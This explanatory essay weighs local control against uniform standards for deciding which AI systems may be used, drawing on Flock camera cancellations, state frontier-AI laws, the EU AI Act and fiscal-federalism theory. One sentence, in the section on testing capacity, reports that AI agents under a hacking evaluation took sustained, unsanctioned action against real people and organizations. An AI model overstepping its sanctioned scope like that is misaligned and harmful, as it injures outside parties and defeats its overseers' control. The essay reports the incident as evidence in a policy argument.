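# Local choice versus uniform standards in deciding which AI systems are acceptable

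## Who decides whether an AI system may be used

In the United States, city councils, county boards, state legislatures and federal agencies each control part of the decision about which AI systems people may use and on what terms. The European Union divides these decisions differently, among the Union itself, its 27 member states and their cities. Two governments often make opposite decisions about the same product, and legislators, companies and scholars disagree about whether governments should be free to do so.

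The City of Newburgh and the Town of Newburgh are separate, neighboring municipalities in New York's Hudson Valley. Both have used license plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles and make their plates, times and places searchable. In late September 2026 the city council voted to end its contract with Flock Safety, the largest company in the business (Guerra, 2026, *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*). The town still uses its cameras, according to a database of canceled contracts kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over the use of the cameras in two other cities.

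The city took months to reach its decision. A first vote on a ban failed in August, according to *Newburgh City Council can't get Flock ban over the line* (2026), a report from the regional public radio station WAMC, although the members who withheld their support said they also opposed Flock. Councilman Ronald Zorrilla warned that the contract had no termination clause and that leaving at once could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Councilwoman Tamika Stewart wanted rules on who could search the data, whichever company supplied the system. Mayor Torrance Harvey worried that the state agency whose grant had paid for the cameras might also cut funding for the city's youth programs. The council had to consider what the city could legally and financially do, as well as whether the technology was acceptable.

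By October 22, 2026, the Institute for Justice had listed 284 Flock cancellations since the start of 2025, though Newburgh appears twice, so the true figure is a little lower. Earlier in 2026, Flock said it had about 5,000 contracts with cities, according to *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*, a report by the television station KTVU, so most of its customers had stayed.

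### Five decisions

A government that finds an AI system acceptable or unacceptable needs a legal act to put that view into effect. Five kinds of act cover most cases, and different levels of government are responsible for them.

| Decision | Who usually decides in the United States | Who decides in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or refuse a system for the government's own use | The agency or council that would use it; for police tools, mostly cities and counties | Each city or agency, choosing among systems that EU law allows |
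| Ban a use | Cities for their own departments; states for private companies | The Union, with some room for stricter national bans |
| Require a record or an audit | Cities and states | The Union for high-risk systems; cities may publish more about their own |
| Set duties for companies | States, plus federal agencies in particular sectors | The Union, with national authorities doing much of the enforcement |
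| Set conditions for training or releasing a model | Unsettled between the states and the federal government | The Union, through the European Commission |

Buying is the most local of the five, though different people within a city may make the decision. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council voted unanimously in August 2026 to ask for the city's 20 Flock license-plate cameras to be removed or covered. GBH (2026), the Boston public broadcaster, reported that the authority lay with the police chief, a mayoral appointee. The chief had already suspended the cameras after an officer was accused of using them to track a former partner, and in October the city gave notice that it would not renew its contract (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras by 25,436 to 21,673 in an unofficial count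 (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to act on it.

Saratoga, California, pays the county sheriff for policing, so it lost police use of 72 cameras when Santa Clara County's supervisors ended the sheriff's Flock contract in February 2026. The city had no vote in the decision. It had bought seven of the cameras and residents had bought the other 65, at a total cost of roughly $500,000. The mayor criticized the supervisors in comments to KTVU.

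Refusing a contract is narrower than banning a use, because a city that drops one vendor can sign with another. Brian Hofer of the civil liberties group Secure Justice told KTVU he feared this would happen. A ban applies to any vendor. San Francisco's 2019 ban, one of the cases collected in *AI Localism in Practice* by Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, stopped the police and other city departments from using facial recognition on residents. El Paso, Texas, went part of the way in September 2026, when its council shut down 150 license plate readers and barred officials from installing more without its approval. City bans seldom cover private businesses, though Portland, Oregon, passed an ordinance in 2020 against facial recognition in shops and other places open to the public. States more often write the rules for private users. Illinois, for instance, has required companies since 2008 to get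 a person's consent before collecting face or fingerprint data.

Records and audits show how an AI system is used without shutting it down. Some cities publish registers of the algorithms they use, and some have surveillance-technology ordinances that require public review before the police acquire a tool. New York City extends this approach to private firms. Since 2023 it has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Governments also audit themselves. In January 2026 the police chief of Mountain View, California, found that a setting on one Flock camera had let federal agencies search its data for several months of 2024, against city policy and without the department's knowledge. The city council ended the contract the next month.

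States have done the most to set duties for companies that build AI. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compares bills in California, New York and Michigan on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. All three bills required these companies to publish their plans for assessing risk, testing models and keeping them secure. The California and New York bills also required reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both have since become law. California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the trade news site The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The federal government regulates AI sector by sector. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices.

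Conditions on training or release are the strictest, because a company that fails to meet them may not offer the model at all. States have come close to setting them. A California bill, SB-1047, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred companies from deploying a large model in the state if that created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Federal officials can regulate some models through export controls, and bills before Congress would go further.

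### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state. It bans certain practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for systems in high-risk areas, such as hiring and policing, and separate duties for general-purpose models. One stated aim of the Act is to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI unless the Act allows them.

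It does allow some. Live facial recognition by police in public spaces is the clearest case: the Act permits it only for narrow purposes, and each member state then decides whether to permit even those. Member states may also protect workers more strongly against their employers' use of AI. On records, the Act sets up an EU database for most high-risk systems, though police and migration uses go into a section closed to the public. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

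A European city therefore keeps the decision to buy or refuse almost intact and has little say in the other four.

### Why cities have only the powers their state gives them

An American city that wants a stricter rule than its state's needs the legal power to make one. The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and does not mention cities. States create cities, by charter or by statute, and can change or remove their powers. The Supreme Court stated this principle in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), when it let Pennsylvania merge Allegheny into Pittsburgh over the objections of Allegheny's voters.

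A city's power to decide whether an AI system may be used depends on its state. Some states follow Dillon's Rule, named after the nineteenth-century judge John Dillon. Under it, a city has only the powers that the state has expressly granted and those that necessarily follow from them. Other states grant cities "home rule", a general power over local affairs, though the legislature can usually override local rules on matters that concern the whole state.

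A state can also end a program that a city has chosen, without a general law against the technology, by restricting the use of state land or money. Panama City and Live Oak, Florida, canceled their Flock camera contracts after the state ordered the cameras off its rights of way. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor told state agencies to stop funding the technology.

States have a broad power to legislate for health, safety and welfare that no higher government granted them, while Congress must rely on powers listed in the Constitution, most often its power over interstate commerce. Like Congress, the EU has limited powers, which its members gave it by treaty. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to build a single market, which helps explain why the Act leaves so little room for national additions.

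### Preemption, floors and ceilings

When a lower government's rule conflicts with a higher government's law, the higher law usually overrides it. This is called *preemption*. For example, Birmingham, Alabama, voted to raise the minimum wage within the city, and in 2016 the state passed a law that voided the increase.

A *floor* is a minimum standard that a higher government sets and lower ones may exceed. California forbids its police to share license plate data with agencies outside the state. Mountain View's policy went further and required even California agencies to get permission from the city's police first.

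A *ceiling* is a limit that a higher government sets on how strict lower governments' rules can be. Federal law bars states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses, so the Supreme Court struck down a stricter California law on injured pigs in 2012.

A floor preempts weaker rules and a ceiling preempts stricter ones. A law that does both leaves a single rule for everyone, which can be strict or lenient. Preemption can also block existing rules while putting very little in their place. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws when Congress had passed no general AI law of its own. The moratorium's supporters feared a patchwork of different rules for companies to follow in each state.

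### Deploying a system and developing a model

A company develops a model by designing and training it. Deploying a system comes later and means putting it to use in some place, for some group of people. The same model can run behind a chatbot in Ohio and a hospital's records software in Spain.

A city has real control over deployment on its own streets, where it can take down cameras that record passing drivers. It has almost none over development, because the training happens elsewhere and the finished model has the same abilities whatever one city buys. The deployment bar in New York's original bill had the same limit. It would have kept a dangerous model out of New York, but the company could still have released the model in New Jersey, and from there it could have caused mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage in New York.

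A duty that one large state places on AI development also tends to affect the rest of the country, because a company that trains one model for every state cannot easily make it safer for Californians alone. Phillips-Robins and Singer expected laws in states this large to have effects beyond their borders, and some state legislators hoped to set a national standard by default.

License plate readers fall between local choice and uniform standards. Each camera is a local deployment, but one company writes the software and chooses its default settings. In August 2026, WAMC reported, Flock announced that many safeguards it had offered as options would become mandatory for its police customers by January 1. It also cut the standard period for keeping data from 30 days to seven. No government made these decisions, which changed the terms for thousands of police agencies at once.

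### Three positions

People who agree about a particular system can still disagree about who should rule on it. Supporters of *local choice* want each city or state to decide whether and on what terms anyone may use an AI system in its territory. Supporters of a *uniform standard* want one rule to apply everywhere under a higher government. Supporters of a *floor* want the higher government to set a common minimum and let cities and states go beyond it.

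## The argument for local choice

The case for local choice is older than AI. Mid-twentieth-century economists asked when local governments should provide services such as schools and policing, and a Supreme Court justice defended states' freedom to try laws that few others had tried. Advocates of what they call "AI localism" apply these ideas to AI, and most emphasize the idea that people who live with a system understand it best.

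### Fitting the rule to the place

The economist Wallace Oates formalized the best-known argument for local choice in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His *decentralization theorem* applies to a service that people use within a particular area, that has no effects outside it, and that the national government could not provide more cheaply than a local one. According to the theorem, a local government that provides the amount its residents want will do at least as well for them as a national government that provides one uniform amount everywhere.

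A local government could always choose the uniform amount itself. If it chooses something else, it does so because that suits its residents better, and nobody outside loses by it. Where people everywhere want the same thing, local choice and a uniform amount work equally well. The gain from local choice depends mostly on how much people's wants vary from place to place, and on differences in cost, as Oates noted in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002).

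In principle a national government could set a different rule for every town, and local choice would then have no advantage under the theorem. Oates gave two reasons to doubt that a national government would do this. A central agency has trouble finding out what people in each place want, and even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give one area more than another. Both reasons carry over to AI, and Oates meant his guidelines to cover regulation as well as spending. Congress would find it hard to justify allowing license plate readers in the Town of Newburgh while forbidding them in the City of Newburgh next door, but the two local governments reached those opposite results without having to justify the difference to anyone.

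The condition about outside effects is harder to meet. A town's license plate readers also record drivers from the next town, who had no vote on the readers. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, analyzed how such spillovers affect the theorem. In the model, two regions want different amounts of a service, and each benefits in part from what the other spends. The central government counts the benefits to both regions but must set one amount for both, which suits average tastes and so fits neither region. The local governments follow their own residents' tastes but ignore the benefits to the other region.

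Koethenbuerger found that as spillovers between regions grow, the advantage of local choice over central government can at first increase, rather than steadily shrink as one would expect. This is because local governments sometimes spend more in total than the central government would, so each region has more to gain from the other's spending. It happens only where local choice is already better. Once spillovers are large enough, the central government does better, as Oates's theorem suggests. The model covers only spillovers that help neighbors, whereas many worries about AI concern harm to them.

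The theorem also assumes that a local government does what its residents want. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, found a large case in which that is doubtful. The Affordable Care Act let states extend Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to more adults. The federal government paid the full cost at first and 90% later. A state's Republican vote share predicted very accurately when it joined, and the states that held out had a larger share of residents who stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it signed up. Many voters in the states that held out may have opposed the expansion despite the greater need, but those states do not seem to have fitted the program to local needs.

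### Moving to a place that suits

Economists had long recognized that it is hard to find out how much of a public service people want. Anyone who admits to wanting it may have to pay more tax, so a rational person understates the wish and hopes that others will pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live, much as shoppers do by choosing what to buy. A family that cares about schools moves to a town with good ones, and a golfer may prefer a town with a municipal course. If there are enough towns with different combinations of services and taxes, most households can come close to what they want without any council changing its policy.

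Tiebout's model assumes that people can move freely, know what each community offers and charges, have many communities to choose from, and live on dividends, so that no job ties them to one place. It also assumes that no community's services help or harm its neighbors, and that each community has a best size and tries to reach it and stay there. Tiebout called the model extreme and conceded that moving has costs, that nobody has perfect knowledge, and that a town suffers when its neighbor polices badly. He also thought the argument was weaker for states than for local governments, which matters for AI because states write more of the rules for companies.

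Few people would move over a camera policy. A household that picks a town also picks its rents, schools, taxes and commute, so a move would show what the household thinks of the cameras only if they outweighed all of these. People do move when the stakes are larger. Oates cited research by Jonah Gelbach, which found that the level of welfare payments influenced where recipients in the United States chose to live. A camera policy could matter enough to make a few people move, such as someone whom a police officer had tracked through license plate data.

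Another problem is that residents may know too little to choose well. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) describes a puzzle in research on Tiebout's model. Areas with many separate municipalities seem to supply public services more efficiently than areas with one large government, as Tiebout would predict. Yet studies of individuals find that many people know little about what their local government does, so it is hard to see how their choices could produce this result. AI adds to the problem because a resident can see a camera on a pole but not the setting that controls who may search its records. In Mountain View, even the police department did not know for months that federal agencies had access.

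Moving also gives little protection from a system that records visitors. A resident of the City of Newburgh who dislikes license plate readers will still pass the town's cameras whenever they drive through it.

### Trying a rule in one state

A famous argument for local choice comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma had declared the sale of ice a public business and required a license, which a state commission could refuse if existing plants already met local needs. The New State Ice Company, which had a license, sued to stop Ernest Liebmann from selling ice without one, and the Supreme Court ruled for Liebmann. Brandeis wrote that one brave state could, if its people wished, "serve as a laboratory" and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

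In the middle of the Depression, some business leaders wanted to extend this kind of licensing to every industry with too much capacity. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether they were right and that the cure might be worse than the disease. He thought states should be allowed to try it because nobody knew, and he pointed to aviation, which people had thought impossible until trial and error produced it. His argument suits AI well, because nobody has much evidence yet about which rules work.

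Brandeis's dissent supports local choice less than its admirers sometimes suppose. He was objecting to a court that had stopped an experiment, and he wanted both "the States and the Nation" to have the power to experiment, so his argument is not a reason for Congress to keep out of AI. The case also concerned ice, which a footnote in the dissent describes as a local business because freight cost a lot relative to the price and the ice melted in storage. An AI model loses nothing when it is sent to another state. When a city tries out license plate readers, most of the effects stay within the city, at least until it shares the data. But if a state invited developers to skip safety testing, it would be experimenting on everyone within reach of the model.

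Some supporters of state power accept such spillovers. *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, an essay in Democracy Journal, acknowledges their drawbacks but treats them partly as a benefit, because they make people from red and blue states live with each other's policies and argue about them. This argument is easier to accept when the spillover is another state's hiring audit than when it is a mass-casualty accident.

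### Whether anyone learns from the experiments

An experiment is useful to other places only if some government runs it, someone measures the result, and others copy what worked.

A policy experiment is costly for the government that goes first, while others can read the results for free, so each government has a reason to wait. The legal scholars Galle and Leahy examined this free-rider problem in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009). In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), Strumpf used a formal model to show that the problem gets worse as the number of governments grows, but that decentralization has an offsetting advantage when several policies are worth testing. In the model, the central government can test only one policy at a time, while local governments can test several at once because each learns more by trying something new than by repeating a neighbor's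 test.

*Laboratories of Democracy*, a paper in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, models politicians who experiment to build their reputations. In the model, people learn more under local government only if the districts are sufficiently alike. This makes it harder to rely on Oates and Brandeis together, because Oates's gains are largest where places differ, while lessons transfer best between similar places. Both arguments can hold only if residents' preferences differ from place to place but a tool works in much the same way in each. License plate readers may meet this condition, since a camera that misreads plates in one city will probably misread them in the next, however differently residents of the two cities feel about being recorded.

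States may also lack the money and staff to design experiments. According to The Living Library's summary of their paper, Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken argue that interest groups, activists and funders now do most of the work that new state policies require, and that these networks are the real laboratories.

The best evidence that states learn from one another concerns health insurance for poor children, which a federal program in the late 1990s let states provide in different ways. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) compared every pair of states each year from 1998 to 2001 to test what led one to change its program to match the other's. States were more likely to copy successful policies than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and it mattered more to legislatures than to administrative agencies. States also copied those with similar politics,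 populations and budgets, not just their neighbors. In later work, described by the University of Virginia's Batten School in *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, Volden found that states are more likely to drop a policy after similar programs fail elsewhere, but only if they have highly professional legislatures rather than part-time "citizen legislatures" like Virginia's.

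However, a state may copy another's policy without having learned that it works. States adopted lotteries partly because their residents were crossing state lines to buy tickets, according to *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), an overview of the research. Lawmakers also copy policies that have helped their colleagues politically, whether or not those policies worked.

DellaVigna and Kim's larger study poses the most serious problem for the laboratory argument. They collected 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s and estimated how well adoption by similar states predicted that a state without a law would later adopt it. They measured similarity by geography, population and economy, presidential vote, and party control of the state government. Geography was the best predictor up to the 1990s, and party control has been the best since 2000. On a common scale, geography scored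 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s, so neighbors still matter. In the 2010s, party control scored 0.64 for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

Voters might have sorted themselves into states that want different things, which would be local choice working as Oates described. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by adding survey measures of voters' policy views and migration between states to their analysis. The score for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. Among policies that economists had evaluated, they found that party had gained influence over the spread of both those that worked and those that did not.

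Most of these results are correlations, and the data do not show whether most of the 602 laws worked. A further test comes closer to showing cause. After 1990, a state's chance of adopting a policy that leaned toward one party rose by about two percentage points when that party took full control of the state government. This is a large rise, since the average chance of adopting a given law in a given year has lately been about 5%. There was no such effect before 1990. A subject can also become partisan without starting out that way. Party control did not predict which states adopted vaccination laws after 1980, but it did predict which adopted COVID rules.

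Cities often ignore their own results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomized trials of small changes to their communications with residents. The cities kept a tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones they kept. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent out, which suggests that habit counted for more than the findings. These changes were cheap and the cities had evidence about them, whereas a council deciding about a surveillance system seldom has a randomized trial to consult.

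Cities often don't measure the results of their AI policies. The GovLab, a research center that collects examples of local AI policy, reported in *AI Localism in Action* (2025) that cities' initiatives are "rarely monitored or shared across jurisdictions". Many end up in internal files, so the next city starts from scratch. The GovLab's public collection of local policies may help cities share them, but a list of policies does not show which ones worked.

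Even when local experiments succeed, they can lead to a national standard. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2015) described a proposal for a national "tournament" in which states try different solutions and the rest must then adopt the winner's. Oates also noted that several US policies began in cities or states and became national after they succeeded. On this view, local variety is much more useful before the best rule is known than afterwards.

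### Living with the system

The remaining argument is that local governments are better informed and more accountable. Residents see what a system does on their streets, and they can vote out the officials who bought it. In a passage that Koethenbuerger quotes, Oates wrote that local governments are "presumably much closer to the people" and know local preferences and costs better than a central agency could.

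League City's vote on its cameras is a good example of what he had in mind. In other places residents have a less direct say. The decision was up to an appointed police chief in New Bedford and to the county's supervisors in Saratoga. Residents also don't know everything that matters about a system. They can judge whether they feel watched or whether the police have become heavy-handed, but not how often the system makes mistakes or who else has searched its data. A distant regulator with access to the company's records might know more about both.

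### AI localism

*Realizing the Potential of AI Localism*, a 2020 Project Syndicate essay by Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane, argued that national governments were focused on winning a race for dominance in AI and had paid less attention to regulating its uses. Cities were filling the gap, it said, with policy experiments that would yield lessons for everyone. This is Brandeis's argument applied to cities instead of states. *The AI Localism Canvas* (Verhulst, Young and Sloane 2021) offered a framework for sorting and assessing such efforts, and its examples include San Francisco's ban on facial recognition.

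In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) rely more on the argument from knowledge. They write that people in different countries may hold different values about AI in health care, and that the people affected should deliberate about it. They expect residents to trust decisions they can see and influence, and to give a system a "social license", an informal consent that goes beyond legal compliance. They prefer citizens' assemblies, which are randomly selected, broadly representative groups that take time to learn about an issue and agree on proposals. Such assemblies would partly answer the objection about knowledge, since their members hear from experts before they decide.

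Verhulst and Chwalisz mainly criticize a plan for a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI. No world government exists to carry out its recommendations, and they point out that the 2022 global assembly on climate produced seven one-sentence statements and, as far as they can see, no concrete result. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to a national legislature or to the European Union, which can fine companies. Verhulst and Chwalisz also propose citizens' assemblies to advise on EU policy. They do not measure whether local decisions have earned more trust. They cite 153 examples in the GovLab's database, which shows that local AI policy is common but not that it works better. Marcucci, González Alarcón and Verhulst (2025), in *AI Localism*, leave open a related question, whether a framework that describes what cities do can also be used to decide what they should do.

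AI localism is a milder position than pure local choice. Verhulst and Chwalisz want a "multi-layered governance model" with local and global parts, and they say they do not reject global rules. A supporter of uniform minimum standards could agree with nearly all of their position.

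## The argument for one uniform standard

Supporters of a uniform standard agree that AI crosses borders too easily for each place to set its own rules, but they disagree about what the standard should require. Some want a light one, so that companies can build and sell AI across a whole country without meeting different demands in each state, while others want a strict one, so that people get the same protection wherever they live. Many on each side would probably prefer separate state laws to the other side's standard.

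### One light rule

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, December 2025), President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". He argued that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", and that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House added that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy and that American companies should not face limits that their foreign competitors do not.

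In March 2026 the White House turned these complaints into recommendations to Congress. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called AI development "inherently interstate" and asked Congress to stop states from regulating it. Under its proposals, states could not penalize a developer because someone else had used its model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything people may lawfully do without it. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own use of AI, including in policing. If Congress treated a city's purchases like its state's, the City of Newburgh could still drop its license plate readers. The light-rule camp is mainly trying to limit the duties that states place on companies.

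Supporters of a uniform standard worry that the strictest state's duties on developers would reach the whole country, so customers in the other 49 states would help pay for safety measures they had no vote on. The libertarian Reason Foundation warned in *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* that California could gain power over the technology nationwide in this way. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favors light regulation, argued in testimony to Congress that the founders gave it power over interstate commerce to remove such barriers.

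The evidence so far supports this worry only in part. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding proposals had failed and the milder ones had become law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement from SB-1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. But Illinois requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they did. An evaluation done for Illinois will cover a model that people use in every state.

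The argument about small firms is weaker for laws on frontier developers. California aimed its main duties at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and New York adopted the same threshold, so most start-ups have little to comply with. Laws on the use of AI, such as New York City's hiring audits, do apply to ordinary businesses. The number of bills also overstates the burden. The White House fact sheet cited more than 1,000 state bills, but states enacted 145 of the 1,208 introduced in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

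The White House also seems to object to some duties whether or not they differ between states. The Next Web reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill used the same training-compute threshold as California's law and was so close to that law that it would have added little to the patchwork of state rules. The White House still told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate.

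A single light rule has a respectable precedent in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, the act greatly reduced federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better. But the act covered a few subjects in one industry, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have covered almost any state law regulating AI models or automated decisions.

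Having one light rule is also different from having none. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that when Congress has displaced state law, it has typically replaced it with a federal rule, and that the Supreme Court requires some federal scheme for the private companies concerned. The March framework comes close to having no rule. It proposes a national standard but opposes any new federal rulemaking body, relying instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. No existing agency has general-purpose models as its area of responsibility.

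### One strict rule

The European Union complained about differing rules before Trump did. The preamble to the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) warns that diverging national rules could fragment the market and leave companies unsure of the law. Unlike Trump, the EU's legislators concluded that the Union needed "a consistent and high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights.

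The appeal to rights directly challenges Oates's theorem, which assumes that places may reasonably want different amounts of a public service. A right protects a person even when most of the neighbors would rather not provide that protection. An employer whose software rejects applicants because of their race wrongs them whatever the majority in their town prefers, and moving to another town is a poor remedy.

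The EU has not fully followed this reasoning. Whether the police may use live facial recognition still depends partly on the member state. Equal rights also do not require banning stricter national rules, because a Belgian loses nothing if Austria protects Austrians better.

The argument from danger goes further, since the victims of a dangerous model may live far from the government that allowed it. Some who make this argument also fear that states would weaken their rules to attract developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, is an extreme version of this approach. Its parties would promise not to develop superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) by any means. They would also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries that had not signed from developing it. Only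 parties could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

Whether such a treaty is wise depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. The reasoning does not support a world rule for license plate readers. By the same reasoning, a national rule is not enough for the most dangerous models, since one government cannot stop developers in other countries. Trump's camp uses that fact to argue against strict American rules, which it says would only help competitors abroad.

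The last argument is practical. Testing an advanced model takes skills, computing power and access that few governments have. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and it has tested more than 30. The institute warned that developers and policymakers who spend little on testing may underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as the legal news service MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Some tests are also too risky for a city's technology office to run responsibly. During a routine evaluation of hacking skills, the institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

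Even national governments struggle to pay for this work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), needed at least $84 million a year to do what the administration had asked of it. CAISI's operating budget at the time was $15 million. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the news site Transformer, CAISI's duties are not written into law, so a later administration could drop them.

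Scarce expertise is a good reason to have one well-funded evaluator, but the evaluator need not make the rules. CAISI and the British institute have tested a Chinese model together, although they answer to different governments. States could use the same evaluator's results and still disagree about which risks to accept.

### Lessons from international bodies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, draws on the history of international organizations to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of having one global body govern AI. The cases are illustrations rather than a systematic sample, and all involve national governments that could refuse to join. Some of the lessons still apply to cities and states.

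A central body has more power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Where authority is scattered, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. The argument about power also applies to cities. Flock has thousands of public customers, and each one bargains alone over how long the company keeps data or how to end a contract. A state that set terms for all its cities would have more leverage.

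Central bodies also save effort. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements require more meetings and reports, which poorer countries and campaign groups are least able to keep up with. Similarly, a civil liberties group cannot attend every city council meeting about cameras, while a large vendor can send a salesperson to most.

However, central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected talks on AI to be especially slow, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do. A federal government or the EU avoids part of this problem because it can bind members that object, but it still has to pass the law. EU legislators scheduled all of the AI Act's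 rules to apply by August 2027, six years after the European Commission proposed it. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom who supports federal oversight, called Congress gridlocked and a patchwork seemingly inevitable.

Treaty negotiators must also balance strictness against the number of countries that will join. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. A federal law differs in that California cannot decline to join it, but its sponsors in Congress may likewise have to weaken it to win enough votes.

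Cihon and colleagues were less sure about *forum shopping*, taking an issue to whichever body will give the answer one wants. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a United Nations trade body eventually to the World Trade Organization, over the objections of poorer countries. But when talks on conventional weapons stalled, campaigners against landmines left and won a separate treaty banning the mines. Similarly, Americans who want rules for AI developers have gone to state legislatures while Congress fails to act. A federal law that barred state rules would close that route.

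Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted or supported one another before building a new one.

### When the single rule is wrong

A mistake in a uniform standard can affect everyone the standard covers. The EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member countries, gives a mild example. It required every company that provides or uses AI to make sure its staff understood the technology well enough. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, legislators softened this requirement, conceding that it did not suit every company and weighed most on smaller ones. They also deferred the dates for the rules on high-risk systems, admitting that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

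The correction was uniform too. Across the Union, the same law banned AI systems used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Under local choice, campaigners would have had to win this ban country by country.

American federal policy has changed faster, and in both directions, because a president can impose a national policy in weeks and a successor can revoke it as quickly. President Biden's 2023 order made developers evaluate their most powerful models and share the results with the government. The Next Web reported that Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025, ending a nationwide safety requirement. Then in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a mandatory review of such models before release, then settled on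 a voluntary one in June. On June 12 it also barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable.

A single rulemaker also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues mention accusations that companies had too much influence over the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. The Next Web reported that a US political fund launched by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to back candidates who favor uniform federal rules and light regulation. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the largest technology firms want a more permissive legal environment as well as clarity. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who want AI safeguards.

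Splitting authority offers only limited protection against this. Cihon and colleagues noted that powerful companies can afford to send people to every forum, while smaller groups cannot. CSIS found largely the same companies lobbying on state, federal and European rules. New York's first bill and one version of California's required outside evaluations, but legislators in both states removed the requirement amid industry opposition, while Illinois kept it. Having several legislatures made a difference here, since a single national bill might have lost the requirement altogether.

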